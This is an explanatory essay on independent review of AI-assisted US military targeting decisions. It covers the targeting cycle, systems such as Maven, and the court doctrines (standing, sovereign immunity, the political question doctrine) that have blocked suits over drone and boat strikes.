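# Independent review of AI-assisted military and security decisions made by the executive

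## What would an independent body be reviewing, and where does AI enter?

Armed forces and security agencies decide whom to watch, whom to put on a list, and whom or what to attack. In nearly every state these decisions belong to the executive, the branch of government that commands those forces and agencies under a president or cabinet. The executive makes most of these decisions in secret, and it increasingly uses AI software to sift intelligence and recommend targets or suspects. Independent review means that a body outside this chain of command examines the decision. The body may be a court, an inspector, a commission or a parliamentary committee, as long as the officials under review cannot freely appoint or remove its members or withhold information the body needs.

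An independent body would usually review a series of decisions rather than a single order to fire. An air strike is part of what armed forces call the targeting cycle: somebody finds a possible target, somebody nominates it, lawyers and commanders consider it, a unit strikes it, and analysts assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a public manual, describes the American version in detail and divides it into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. US commanders must follow the manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else.

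### The targeting cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation. The commander issues targeting guidance based on the aims of the president and the secretary of defense. The guidance sets which kinds of target come first, what forces may do to them, and which subordinates may approve targets on the commander's behalf. An investigator checking whether the right person approved a strike would start with this guidance.

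Target development comes next. Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse holds missile parts. They open an electronic target folder, which collects the intelligence, planning and legal material about the building under one identification number. Once the folder meets a fixed standard, the warehouse goes onto a list of candidate targets. The commander then decides whether to ask intelligence agencies to vet it, which means commenting on whether the building is what the analysts think it is. The agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike.

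A board or similar group must validate every candidate target against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may fire) and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. That law requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and to take precautions for civilians' safety. It also forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list, perhaps with restrictions. Staff separately keep a no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals and schools. From the target lists, they draft a ranked list for the coming period.

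In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers match weapons to the target, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage. If the estimate exceeds the limit for that theater of war, the decision moves up to the secretary of defense or the president. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the ranked list, and the air, land and naval commanders issue tasking orders. In the fifth phase, the units plan and carry out their missions. They must confirm the target's identity and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. In the last phase, analysts assess the damage, including damage to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. A military lawyer advises at every phase, but the commander makes the decisions.

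A strike that goes through all this produces many records: the guidance, the folder, the lists, the weapon calculation, the collateral damage estimate, the order and the damage assessment. A strike on a target found during the day's operations probably produces fewer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to these "dynamic" targets but accept that analysts may know less about them before the strike, and they want decisions on the most urgent ones made very quickly.

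### Where AI enters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to find, rank or recommend targets or suspects, while a person formally makes the decision. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

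Maven's first job is to sort data. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models go through satellite and drone footage and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. Maven also nominates potential targets, before and during a war, by checking military databases against open sources such as social media, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

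The next step is choosing a weapon. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the system considers stockpiles and past performance when it recommends weapons. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), also citing press reports, says the Pentagon uses AI to help evaluate whether a strike is legal. If that is right, software now contributes to almost every phase after the commander's guidance, including legal review.

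The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about one target every four minutes, day and night. Each target may have received more than four minutes of thought, because many people work in parallel and planners had built a database of possible targets beforehand. But the rate gives an idea of the workload an outside body would face if it tried to read every target folder.

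Reporters disagree about what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did within Maven. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), the Washington Post's sources said that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One says Claude does not itself recommend targets and mainly helps the operator work with Maven's other components. Both may be roughly right if the Post's sources meant the combined system. An investigator would still have to find out which component produced a given target nomination, because the components make different mistakes, such as a vision model mislabeling a roof or a language model garbling a summary.

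DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that he named no particular system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators much the same. Critics mostly do not deny that a person approves each strike, but they doubt how much the approval is worth at such a pace. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* warns that officers may come to rely too much on the system, which psychologists call automation bias.

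The evidence on whether military personnel over-rely on AI advice is thin and mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, then a chance to change their answer. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less than comparable members of the public did. This is mildly reassuring about military training, but the study was a survey with a median length of 12 minutes and no lives at stake. The paper also cites earlier research in which people over-relied on automation more when it was consistently accurate, so a more accurate Maven could get less scrutiny from the officers who use it.

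Commanders answer for their targeting decisions whatever tools they use, but the law sets no other explicit limit on AI in the process, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. To answer that, a reviewer needs the target folder and some account of what the software showed the officer and how often it had been wrong before.

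Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. The landmine is a crude precursor, and Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a retired general on a modern version, a gun whose AI-equipped sensor detects movement and fires. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses intermediate cases, in which software takes over only for the "last mile" or only when the link to the operator fails. American policy permits autonomous weapons after a review by senior officials.

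A reviewer would examine different decisions for decision support and for autonomous weapons. When AI only supports the decision to strike a warehouse, an officer approves the strike, and there should be a file explaining why. When an autonomous weapon strikes the warehouse, the last human decision was to release it in a certain area, for a certain time and with certain settings, and nobody chose the warehouse itself. A reviewer would then have to judge the release and the tests that persuaded officials that the weapon was fit to use there.

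### What review can mean

Reviews differ first in timing. With advance approval, a reviewer must agree before officials act, as when police in many countries need a judge's warrant to search a home. After-the-fact review examines an action already taken, through a lawsuit, inquiry or investigation. Advance approval can save the people in the warehouse, but the reviewer has to work at the speed of the operation and usually hears only the executive's side. A later reviewer has time and knows what happened. Later review comes too late for the dead, but it can lead to compensation or punishment and shape what officials expect the next time.

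Reviews also differ in whether they examine one decision or the system that produces many. Lawyers call the second kind programmatic review. For the warehouse, reviewing the decision means reading its folder, while programmatic review means asking how often the software mislabels buildings, how old the underlying imagery may be, and what analysts must do before they confirm a label. At 13,000 targets in 38 days, only programmatic review could cover everything, and it suits errors that repeat. But a system that is sound on average can still be wrong about one building, and the family that lived next door has a complaint about that specific decision.

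Reviewers have different powers. Some can only advise. Others can publish their findings, which lets them inform legislators and the press even if they have no authority over generals. A few can issue binding orders that forbid an action or require a remedy.

None of this guarantees independence, for which there are four tests:

- **Appointment and removal.** Who chooses the reviewers, and can the officials under review dismiss them?
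- **Access.** Do the reviewers see the secret material itself, including the target folder and the software's records, or only a summary that the agency has written?
- **Power to start a case.** Can they open an inquiry on their own initiative, or must they wait for a complaint or a request?
- **Power to enforce.** What happens if the executive ignores them?

The checks inside the targeting cycle show why one test is not enough. A commander's lawyer can see secret files that few judges ever will, but is on the commander's own staff and can only advise. The intelligence agencies that vet targets are more distant from the commander, but they too belong to the executive, and the commander need not ask for their opinion. Courts, by contrast, tend to have judges who are hard to remove and orders that bind, but they have to wait until somebody sues.

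### Whether anyone outside should review these decisions

The argument for outside review is that the people who now check targets all answer to the same executive that wants them struck, and the checking has become harder. In Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that operators have exceedingly little time to review each package of intelligence, and that a design flaw in software that handles so much of the work can have outsized effects. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, thinks the choice between human and machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. The executive has a poor record of doing so. Nearly nine months after a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, the Pentagon had not released its findings. The Brennan Center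 reports that the Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and closed most of its civilian protection work.

The argument for leaving such decisions to the executive rests on speed, expertise, secrecy and elections. A missile launcher may stay in view for minutes, and waiting for an outsider to learn the case could lose the attacker the chance or get people on its own side killed. Judges and legislators do not know how to estimate blast damage or weigh a military advantage, as trained staff do. The evidence may come from an intercept or an informant, and disclosure would destroy that source. Voters, who cannot remove a judge, can remove a president who wages war badly. This last point has some recent support, since O'Connor reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that the Iran war had probably contributed to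 the Republicans' midterm defeats in November 2026.

These four reasons differ in strength. Speed is a strong objection to requiring outside approval for a strike on a fleeting target, a weaker one when planners compiled the target list months before the war, and hardly an objection to an inquiry afterwards. The need for expertise and secrecy is harder to overcome because it makes review difficult at any stage, although a reviewing body can hire specialists and hold security clearances. Elections are the weakest reason here, because voters cannot judge a strike whose file stays classified, even if they can judge the war, and the people living near the target have no vote.

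## Who can bring a claim over a strike?

People who have lost a relative in an American strike, or who fear that they are targets themselves, can try to sue in an American court. American judges have almost never decided whether a strike was lawful. The cases usually end earlier, when the government asks the judge to dismiss the suit. At that stage the judge assumes that the claimant's account of the facts is true and considers whether the court may hear the suit. To get past this stage, a claimant has to meet four requirements.

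Standing means that the claimant has suffered a concrete injury, which the defendant caused and which a court can remedy. A cause of action is the legal rule that entitles a person to sue over a given wrong, and without one a claim fails however serious the injury. Sovereign immunity protects a state from suits in its own courts unless the legislature has consented by statute (a waiver). The last requirement, capacity, applies to anyone who sues on behalf of somebody else. It matters here because the person with the strongest complaint about a strike is often dead or in hiding. A relative who sues for them needs a legal position that the court recognises, such as executor of the dead person's estate.

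A claimant must meet all four requirements, so government lawyers need to show only that one is unmet. They can usually do this without discussing the strike.

### Standing when the harm has not happened yet

In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Judge John Bates set out the usual test for standing (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2010). The claimant's injury must be concrete, personal, and actual or imminent rather than hypothetical. The injury must be causally linked to the conduct the claimant objects to, and a ruling in the claimant's favor must be likely to remedy the injury.

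A widow whose husband died in a strike has little trouble meeting the test for standing, at least if she can show whose missile it was. The test is much harder to meet for a person who fears a future strike. The leading case on feared harm, *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), was about surveillance. Amnesty and other groups, lawyers and journalists challenged a 2008 law that let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly talked to people the government would probably want to monitor, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person.

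The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the claimants had no standing. The majority said a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and this one depended on five things all happening: the government would have to target the claimants' contacts, use this law rather than another power, get a secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch the claimants' own conversations. The claimants' travel costs did not give them standing either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. The four dissenters thought the interception was about as likely as most future events that courts take seriously. The majority acknowledged in a footnote that some earlier cases had required only a "substantial risk".

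In another footnote, which matters even more for target lists, the majority rejected a suggestion that the government tell the judge privately whether it was watching the claimants. It reasoned that a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance simply by filing a lawsuit. That reasoning applies at least as well to a list of people to be killed, and it means that a claimant must prove he is on a secret list without any help from those who keep it.

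### A father sues before the strike, and again after it

Anwar al-Aulaqi was a Muslim cleric, born in New Mexico in 1971, who moved to Yemen and joined al-Qaeda's branch there. In 2010 newspapers reported, citing unnamed officials, that both the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command had put him on lists of people they were authorised to kill. His father Nasser, a Yemeni citizen, sued that August. He asked the court to forbid the government to kill his son unless the son posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only lethal force could stop, and to order the government to publish its criteria for targeting US citizens. The government would neither confirm nor deny that any such authorisation existed.

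Bates asked why the government needed a judge's approval to put an American abroad under electronic surveillance when, it argued, no judge could review a decision to kill him. He dismissed the case without answering the question.

The constitutional rights at stake belonged to Anwar, so his father, Nasser, first had to show that he could sue on his son's behalf. A court may let a "next friend" sue for somebody who cannot, as when a relative files a petition for a prisoner held without access to a lawyer. The next friend has to explain why the other person cannot come to court and has to be truly dedicated to that person's best interests. Bates found that Nasser met neither requirement. Anwar could walk into the American embassy in Yemen, and the government had said that it could not lawfully use lethal force against him if he surrendered peacefully. He could also have emailed lawyers from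 hiding. On the second requirement, Anwar had never shown any wish to sue, and he had written that Muslims should not have to accept the rulings of courts that contradict the law of Allah. Bates compared Nasser to parents who try to stop the execution of an adult child who has chosen not to appeal, and courts turn those parents away too.

Nasser also argued that losing his son would injure him personally. Bates did not doubt the grief, but emotional harm counts for standing only if it comes from the invasion of a legally protected interest, and he could find no statute or precedent that protected a parent's relationship with an adult child in this situation. In a footnote, he addressed an appeals court decision that had granted standing to a former circus worker who was attached to some Asian elephants and distressed at their mistreatment. Bates conceded that, at first glance, a father's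 claim should be at least as good. But Congress had passed a law that lets any person sue to protect endangered species, and it had passed nothing similar for the parents of people on target lists. This distinction sounds absurd, but it is a fair account of the doctrine, and it suggests that Congress could change the result.

Bates also dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, which requires American courts to leave some questions to the elected branches. To rule on the father's request, he would have had to decide how closely Anwar was tied to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, whether that branch was part of the enemy in the existing war, whether Anwar was an imminent threat, and whether a less severe measure would be enough. He thought judges had neither the information nor the standards to settle these questions, especially while events were still unfolding. In a passage quoted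 by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he accepted that the doctrine may weaken when a citizen's constitutional rights are at stake, but held that it still applies. He called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling".

He also denied that he was giving the president an unreviewable power to kill any American whom he calls an enemy. *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argued that the decision had exactly this effect, provided the president keeps quiet. A person who does not know he is on a list has no reason to go to an embassy to surrender. One reader replied that the chance to surrender mattered only to the next-friend question, not to the political question ground. The reader seems to be right about the structure of the opinion, but that makes things worse for a future claimant, because the political question ground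 would have remained even if Anwar had sued in his own name.

A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in Yemen on September 30, 2011, along with Samir Khan, another American. Two weeks later a second strike killed Anwar's sixteen-year-old son Abdulrahman, whom the government later said it had not specifically targeted. Nasser sued again, this time as the representative of Anwar's and Abdulrahman's estates, and Khan's mother joined the suit. Nasser now had the capacity to sue that he had lacked before, and the injury was no longer hypothetical.

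They could not sue the United States, because Congress has never waived the government's immunity from claims for damages under the Constitution. Instead, they sued four senior officials personally, including the former defense secretary Leon Panetta. They based their right to sue on *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man to claim damages from federal officers who had searched his home without a warrant, although no statute gave him that right.

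In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the government's argument that the case was a political question. She did not think that the power to wage war let officials kill a citizen without any judicial review. She dismissed the claims over Khan and Abdulrahman because officials had not meant to kill them, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not cover deaths from mere negligence. She found that Anwar's father had plausibly alleged that officials had deprived Anwar of life without due process. But she refused to extend *Bivens* to a military strike abroad, because that would have required judges to examine operational decisions and made officials personally liable for conducting a war. The father therefore had no remedy, even though officials may have violated the Constitution. The families did not appeal.

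The Supreme Court has since narrowed this route further. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the owner of an inn near the Canadian border accused a Border Patrol agent of shoving him to the ground. The court held that a judge should refuse a new damages claim if there is even one reason to think that Congress is better placed to decide whether it should exist. It also held that an agency's internal complaints procedure can be reason enough, even if the complainant takes no part in it and cannot appeal. The court counted national security as a further reason, although the case involved only a scuffle in a driveway. A missile strike would almost certainly give a judge several such reasons. In 2026 the government's lawyers pointed out that the justices had rejected every request to extend *Bivens* in the previous 45 years.

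### The journalist who said he had survived

One claimant appeared to have the evidence of danger that Amnesty had lacked. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held Syria, said that five strikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016, including one in which a drone fired an American Hellfire missile. He concluded that he was on a kill list and asked the court to order the government to remove him or let him contest his listing. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, sued with him. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that SKYNET, a National Security Agency program that searched phone records for patterns typical of terrorist couriers, had flagged Zaidan.

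In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), Judge Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing. SKYNET might well have flagged him, but she found only conjecture connecting this to a decision to kill him. Under this ruling, a bad score from an algorithm is not in itself an injury, and the claimant has to show what officials did with it.

Kareem's claims got further. He had survived five near misses in different places within a couple of months, and Collyer found it plausible that the United States was targeting him. As a citizen he could assert constitutional rights, and she let those claims go forward. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, its power to withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and she dismissed the case in 2019.

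Kareem appealed, and in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) the appeals court in Washington ruled that he had never had standing. Several armed forces were bombing that part of Syria, so the judges thought it only possible that American forces had carried out these strikes and had been targeting him. Because he lacked standing, they did not need to discuss the secrets.

This is defensible as an ordinary reading of the rule that a claim must be plausible. War zones are dangerous, and many people who were on no target list have survived five explosions. But only the government had the flight records and target folders that would have distinguished Kareem from those people, and a claimant can get the other side's documents only after the claim survives a motion to dismiss.

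### *Burnley v. United States*

The most important pending case avoids several of these problems because the strike happened at sea. Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says carry drug traffickers. The attacks had killed at least 239 people by October 2026, according to *Families of Trinidadian men killed in US boat strike demand accountability* (2026), an Al Jazeera story reprinted in the Grenada Chronicle. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and relies on a secret legal memo.

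On October 14, 2025, a missile destroyed a boat on its way from Venezuela to Trinidad and killed all six people aboard. President Trump announced the strike with a video. The families of Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, believe the two men were on the boat, coming home after months of fishing and farm work. Joseph's mother, Lenore Burnley, and Samaroo's sister, Sallycar Korasingh, sued in federal court in Boston on January 27, 2026. Their lawyers are from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Constitutional Rights, the two groups that represented Nasser al-Aulaqi.

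Unlike him, the families could base their cause of action on a statute that covers their situation fairly directly. The Death on the High Seas Act, which Congress passed in 1920 after the sinking of the Titanic, entitles a dead person's representative to sue over a death that a wrongful act caused more than three nautical miles from the American shore. The families also invoked the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' suits for wrongs that violate international law.

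Neither statute waives sovereign immunity, so the families also needed one that does. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, explains that they did not use the Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual route for suing the government over injuries, because it excludes claims for which the law of the sea provides a remedy. It also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so families of people killed on land in Yemen or Iran cannot use it either. The families instead used the Suits in Admiralty Act, another 1920 law, which lets people sue the United States over events at sea if they could have sued a private person in the same circumstances. The article notes that courts long ago applied this act when a Navy jet accidentally fired a missile and destroyed a ship.

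The waiver probably has exceptions, although Congress did not write them into the act. The government would most likely claim the exception for "discretionary functions". It comes from the Federal Tort Claims Act, and several appeals courts, including the one that covers Boston, have read it into the Suits in Admiralty Act. A judge applying it considers whether officials had a real choice about what to do, and then whether it was the kind of policy choice the exception is meant to protect. Courts have applied it even to the field-testing of Agent Orange. The families could answer that nobody has discretion to break a specific legal rule, and that federal law against murder is such a rule. According to Just Security, a judge might hesitate to rely on international law alone for this argument, and the domestic murder statutes are a stronger basis.

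The government might also borrow the exception for combatant activities "during time of war", as an appeals court did in *Koohi*, a case about the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But that court was considering a series of hostile encounters with another country's armed forces, not missile strikes on small boats. According to a New York Times report that the families cite, the administration has maintained that the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on undeclared military action, does not apply to the boat strikes. A judge may question whether the strikes can count as war only for the purpose of immunity.

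No judge has yet had to consider any of this. When the United States (2026) moved to dismiss the case on June 5, it did not argue either exception. It mentioned sensitive military questions and state secrets in its introduction, but made three other arguments. First, it said the Suits in Admiralty Act lets a claimant sue only in the district where a claimant lives or where the ship or cargo is. Because the two women live in Trinidad and blame no ship, it argued, they cannot sue in any US district. Second, it argued that only a court-appointed representative of the estate can sue under the Death on the High Seas Act, and that neither woman had yet been appointed. It called this a lack of "statutory standing", but the issue has nothing to do with injury and is closer to what this section calls capacity. Third, it argued that the Death on the High Seas Act displaced any claim under the Alien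 Tort Statute. The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* (2026) noted that the filing did not address whether the killings were lawful.

The government's argument about where to sue is stronger than it sounds, because the words of the act favor it and its lawyers showed that Congress had considered and dropped a draft with wider options. But a few judges have let foreigners sue in any district, reasoning that they would otherwise have no court. One was a New York judge who allowed a Greek shipping company's suit in 1994. The government says those judges rewrote the statute. If the government is right, Joseph's mother could not sue over his death, although an American resident could sue over a similar one.

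On June 26, the families' lawyers dropped the Alien Tort Statute from their case in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Three days earlier, the Supreme Court had made the statute nearly useless for new human rights claims. Six justices held in *Cisco v. Doe* that courts may not create new causes of action for violations of international norms, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026). The Torture Victim Protection Act addresses extrajudicial killing, but it is no substitute because it covers only people who act under the authority of a foreign nation.

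The lawyers added a second possible waiver, the Public Vessels Act of 1925. The government's own brief had contrasted this law with the Suits in Admiralty Act, because the 1925 law lets a claimant who lives abroad sue in any district. It applies only if a public vessel caused the damage and the claimant's country allows Americans to bring similar suits in its courts. The families argue that an aircraft launched from a Navy ship legally counts as part of the ship. They believe the missile came from such an aircraft, but their evidence is a White House official's remark to reporters about the campaign in general and analysts' conclusions about the weapons used in other strikes. The government knows which aircraft fired the missile but has not identified it.

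The problem with the estates should be fixable, but it has taken most of a year. The United States does not identify the people it kills in these strikes, and the families have no bodies. Before a court in Trinidad can appoint a representative, it has to declare that the men are dead. The families applied in February. The hearing moved from April 29 to May 5, then to May 7, then to May 18. That day the case passed to another judge, who set a date in July and summoned the police and the coast guard to report on the missing men.

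The American case is on hold. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Burnley v. United States* reproduces the court's list of filings as of November 16, 2026. Judge Leo Sorokin set aside the motion to dismiss on July 2 because it attacked a complaint the families had since replaced. A week later, at both sides' request, he suspended the case until the proceedings in Trinidad end. The families will then file a second amended complaint, which the government is expected to move to dismiss too. The time limit for suing runs until October 2027, so even a dismissal over the estates might not be final.

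If the families win, the damages will be modest, because the Death on the High Seas Act compensates only for financial loss, in this case mainly the support that a fisherman and farm worker gave his relatives. A finding that the strike was "wrongful" would matter more, because the judge would have to decide whether there was an armed conflict and whether the men were lawful targets. The families have not alleged that AI helped to choose the boat, but they would face the same requirements if it had.

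### Members of Congress

Legislators sometimes sue, arguing that a president who uses force without authorisation has taken away their power to vote on it. Courts nearly always dismiss these suits for lack of standing. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over a loss of institutional power, because it is not a personal injury. Lower courts applied this rule to members who challenged the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, noting that Congress can still vote to forbid an operation or refuse to fund it. Members who lose such a vote cannot sue instead. For the boat strikes, Congress has failed to pass a measure that would have required its authorisation. A whole chamber that voted to sue would have a stronger argument for standing than a few of its members, but nobody knows whether a court would hear its case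 over a war.

### Two claimants

Suppose the warehouse from the previous section stands in a foreign city. Software labels it a missile store, an officer approves the strike, and the explosion kills a man who lived next door. His widow, who is not American, sues for damages.

The widow has standing because an American missile killed her husband and money is a recognised remedy. If the United States denies the strike, she will need evidence that it was responsible. She can get capacity to sue by having a local court appoint her to represent the estate, though this takes time and lawyers' fees. A cause of action is harder to find. The Death on the High Seas Act does not apply on land, and the Alien Tort Statute no longer helps. A *Bivens* claim would fail even for an American widow, and hers is weaker still because the Constitution generally does not protect foreigners abroad. She could still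 claim wrongful death under the ordinary law of the place where the strike happened, but sovereign immunity bars that claim. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and if she sues the officer instead, a 1988 law substitutes the United States as defendant and the same exclusion applies. If her husband had died in a boat, her legal position would be roughly the same as Lenore Burnley's.

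The second claimant is an American living abroad who believes that the same software has put him on a target list, and he wants a court to order the government to take him off it. He sues in his own name, so capacity is an issue only if he is in hiding and a relative has to sue for him. Immunity is less of a barrier than it was for the widow, because Congress has broadly consented to suits that ask for an order rather than money, except over military authority exercised in the field in time of war. He can base his claim directly on the Constitution, which a foreigner in his position probably could not do.

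A person who believes he is on the government's secret list of targets lacks standing to sue unless he has strong evidence that he is on it. A leaked document showing a high score from an algorithm was not enough for Zaidan, and near misses were not enough for Kareem. The claimant would need something like an official's public statement that he is a target, and perhaps also a strike that only American forces could have carried out. With both, he would probably meet the requirement that defeated Kareem, but the government would then argue, as it did before Judge Bates, that the decision to kill him is a political question.

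## When do courts say a decision to use force is not theirs to judge?

Under the political question doctrine, a court can dismiss a claim at the outset even if the claimant has standing, a cause of action and a waiver of immunity. The doctrine was one of the grounds for dismissing *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, and courts have dismissed other claims over air strikes on that ground alone.

The doctrine goes back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Supreme Court asserted its power to say what the law is and, in the same opinion, put some political questions out of its own reach. The modern version comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), which had nothing to do with war. Voters in Tennessee complained that outdated districts gave their votes too little weight in electing the state legislature. As a law school's teaching page, UMKC's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power*, explains, the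 court agreed to hear them, because a case about politics does not necessarily turn on a political question. It then listed six features that mark such a question:

1. The Constitution assigns the issue to Congress or the president.
2. Judges have no workable standard for resolving it.
3. Nobody could decide it without first making a policy choice of a kind that judges should not make.
4. A ruling would show a lack of respect for the other branches.
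5. The country has an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
6. Several branches giving different answers could embarrass the country.

Any one of these is enough for a judge to dismiss a case, but only if the political question is inseparable from the rest of it. The first two matter most in military cases. The government argues that the decision to attack is the president's because the Constitution makes him commander in chief, and that no law sets a standard for how good his reasons must be.

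### The factory in Sudan

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed hundreds of people. Thirteen days later, President Clinton ordered missile strikes on a training camp in Afghanistan and on the El-Shifa factory in Sudan, which he said was producing an ingredient of nerve gas and had links to Osama bin Laden. The factory's principal owner, Salah Idris, said that it made over half the medicines used in Sudan. American officials did not know who owned the factory when they attacked it. They found out within three days, and anonymous officials then began telling reporters that Idris was a front man for bin Laden.

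Idris and his company sued unsuccessfully for $50 million for the loss of their property. A bill to compensate them died in a House committee, the CIA refused to pay, and a second claim for damages was blocked by sovereign immunity. By the time the full appeals court in Washington heard the second lawsuit, they had dropped any request for money. They wanted only a declaration that the United States broke international law by not compensating them for an attack that was "mistaken and not justified", and a retraction of the statements about bin Laden.

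All nine judges in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* voted to dismiss the case, but they split five to four on the reason. Judge Griffith (2010) wrote for the majority that courts may decide purely legal issues, such as whether the government had authority to act, but not whether a military action was wise. Under this test, a court can decide a case about a bombing, depending on what the claimant asks it to decide.

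Idris's lawyers conceded that no court could say whether the attack had been reasonable at the time. They argued only that it had been a mistake, which sounds like a question of fact about whether the factory made nerve-gas ingredients. Griffith answered that the strike was a mistake only if the president would have held back had he known more, and that a court has no business guessing whether he would have. A judge would also have to invent a standard for how sure a president must be before he acts on intelligence. The request for a retraction failed for much the same reason, because a ruling that Idris had no ties to bin Laden would contradict the president's explanation of the strike. Griffith added that the court was not implying that the attack had been justified.

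This reasoning makes it harder to sue over an AI error. If software mislabels a flour warehouse as a missile store and the military strikes it, a neighbor widowed by the strike would argue, as Idris did, that the strike was a mistake.

The majority did accept that courts review some decisions about who is an enemy. Prisoners can challenge their detention, because the Constitution protects habeas corpus, the right to have a judge examine why somebody is being held. Owners can contest the seizure of assets that the government calls enemy property. When the State Department lists a foreign terrorist organisation, judges may check whether it followed the proper procedure, whether the group is foreign and whether it engages in terrorism, but not whether that terrorism threatens American security. A judge could therefore have examined the evidence of Idris's ties to bin Laden if the government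 had frozen his bank account in the United States or locked him up at Guantanamo Bay, but not when it attacked with a missile.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on this court and now on the Supreme Court, would have dismissed the case because no law gave Idris a right to sue. He objected to the majority's claim that the doctrine applies even where a statute provides for judicial review. He wrote that the Supreme Court had relied on the doctrine only twice in the previous fifty years, and never in a case about the violation of a statute. If Congress limits what the president may do and a court declines to enforce the limit because the subject is political, the president wins without anyone deciding whether Congress was entitled to set it. Kavanaugh wanted judges to address that constitutional question openly. In a separate opinion, Judge Douglas Ginsburg accused the majority of inventing a "political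 decision doctrine", under which courts cannot answer a legal question if the answer might reflect badly on a president's decision.

Kavanaugh's approach might not help the target of a strike, because he also wrote that a statute allowing people to sue over a short bombing campaign in self-defense might well be unconstitutional. But a court following his approach would have to say so if it found such a statute unconstitutional, and Congress would then know the limit on its power.

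The Supreme Court moved in his direction two years later, in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a law entitling Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth on their passports. The State Department refused to do this for a boy named Menachem Zivotofsky, and the appeals court in Washington, in an opinion by Griffith, called the dispute a political question. The justices disagreed. They held that they had to decide only what the statute meant and whether it was constitutional, which courts do routinely, and not whose city Jerusalem was. In 2015 they ruled that the statute was unconstitutional, so Zivotofsky still lost.

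### The strike at Khashamir

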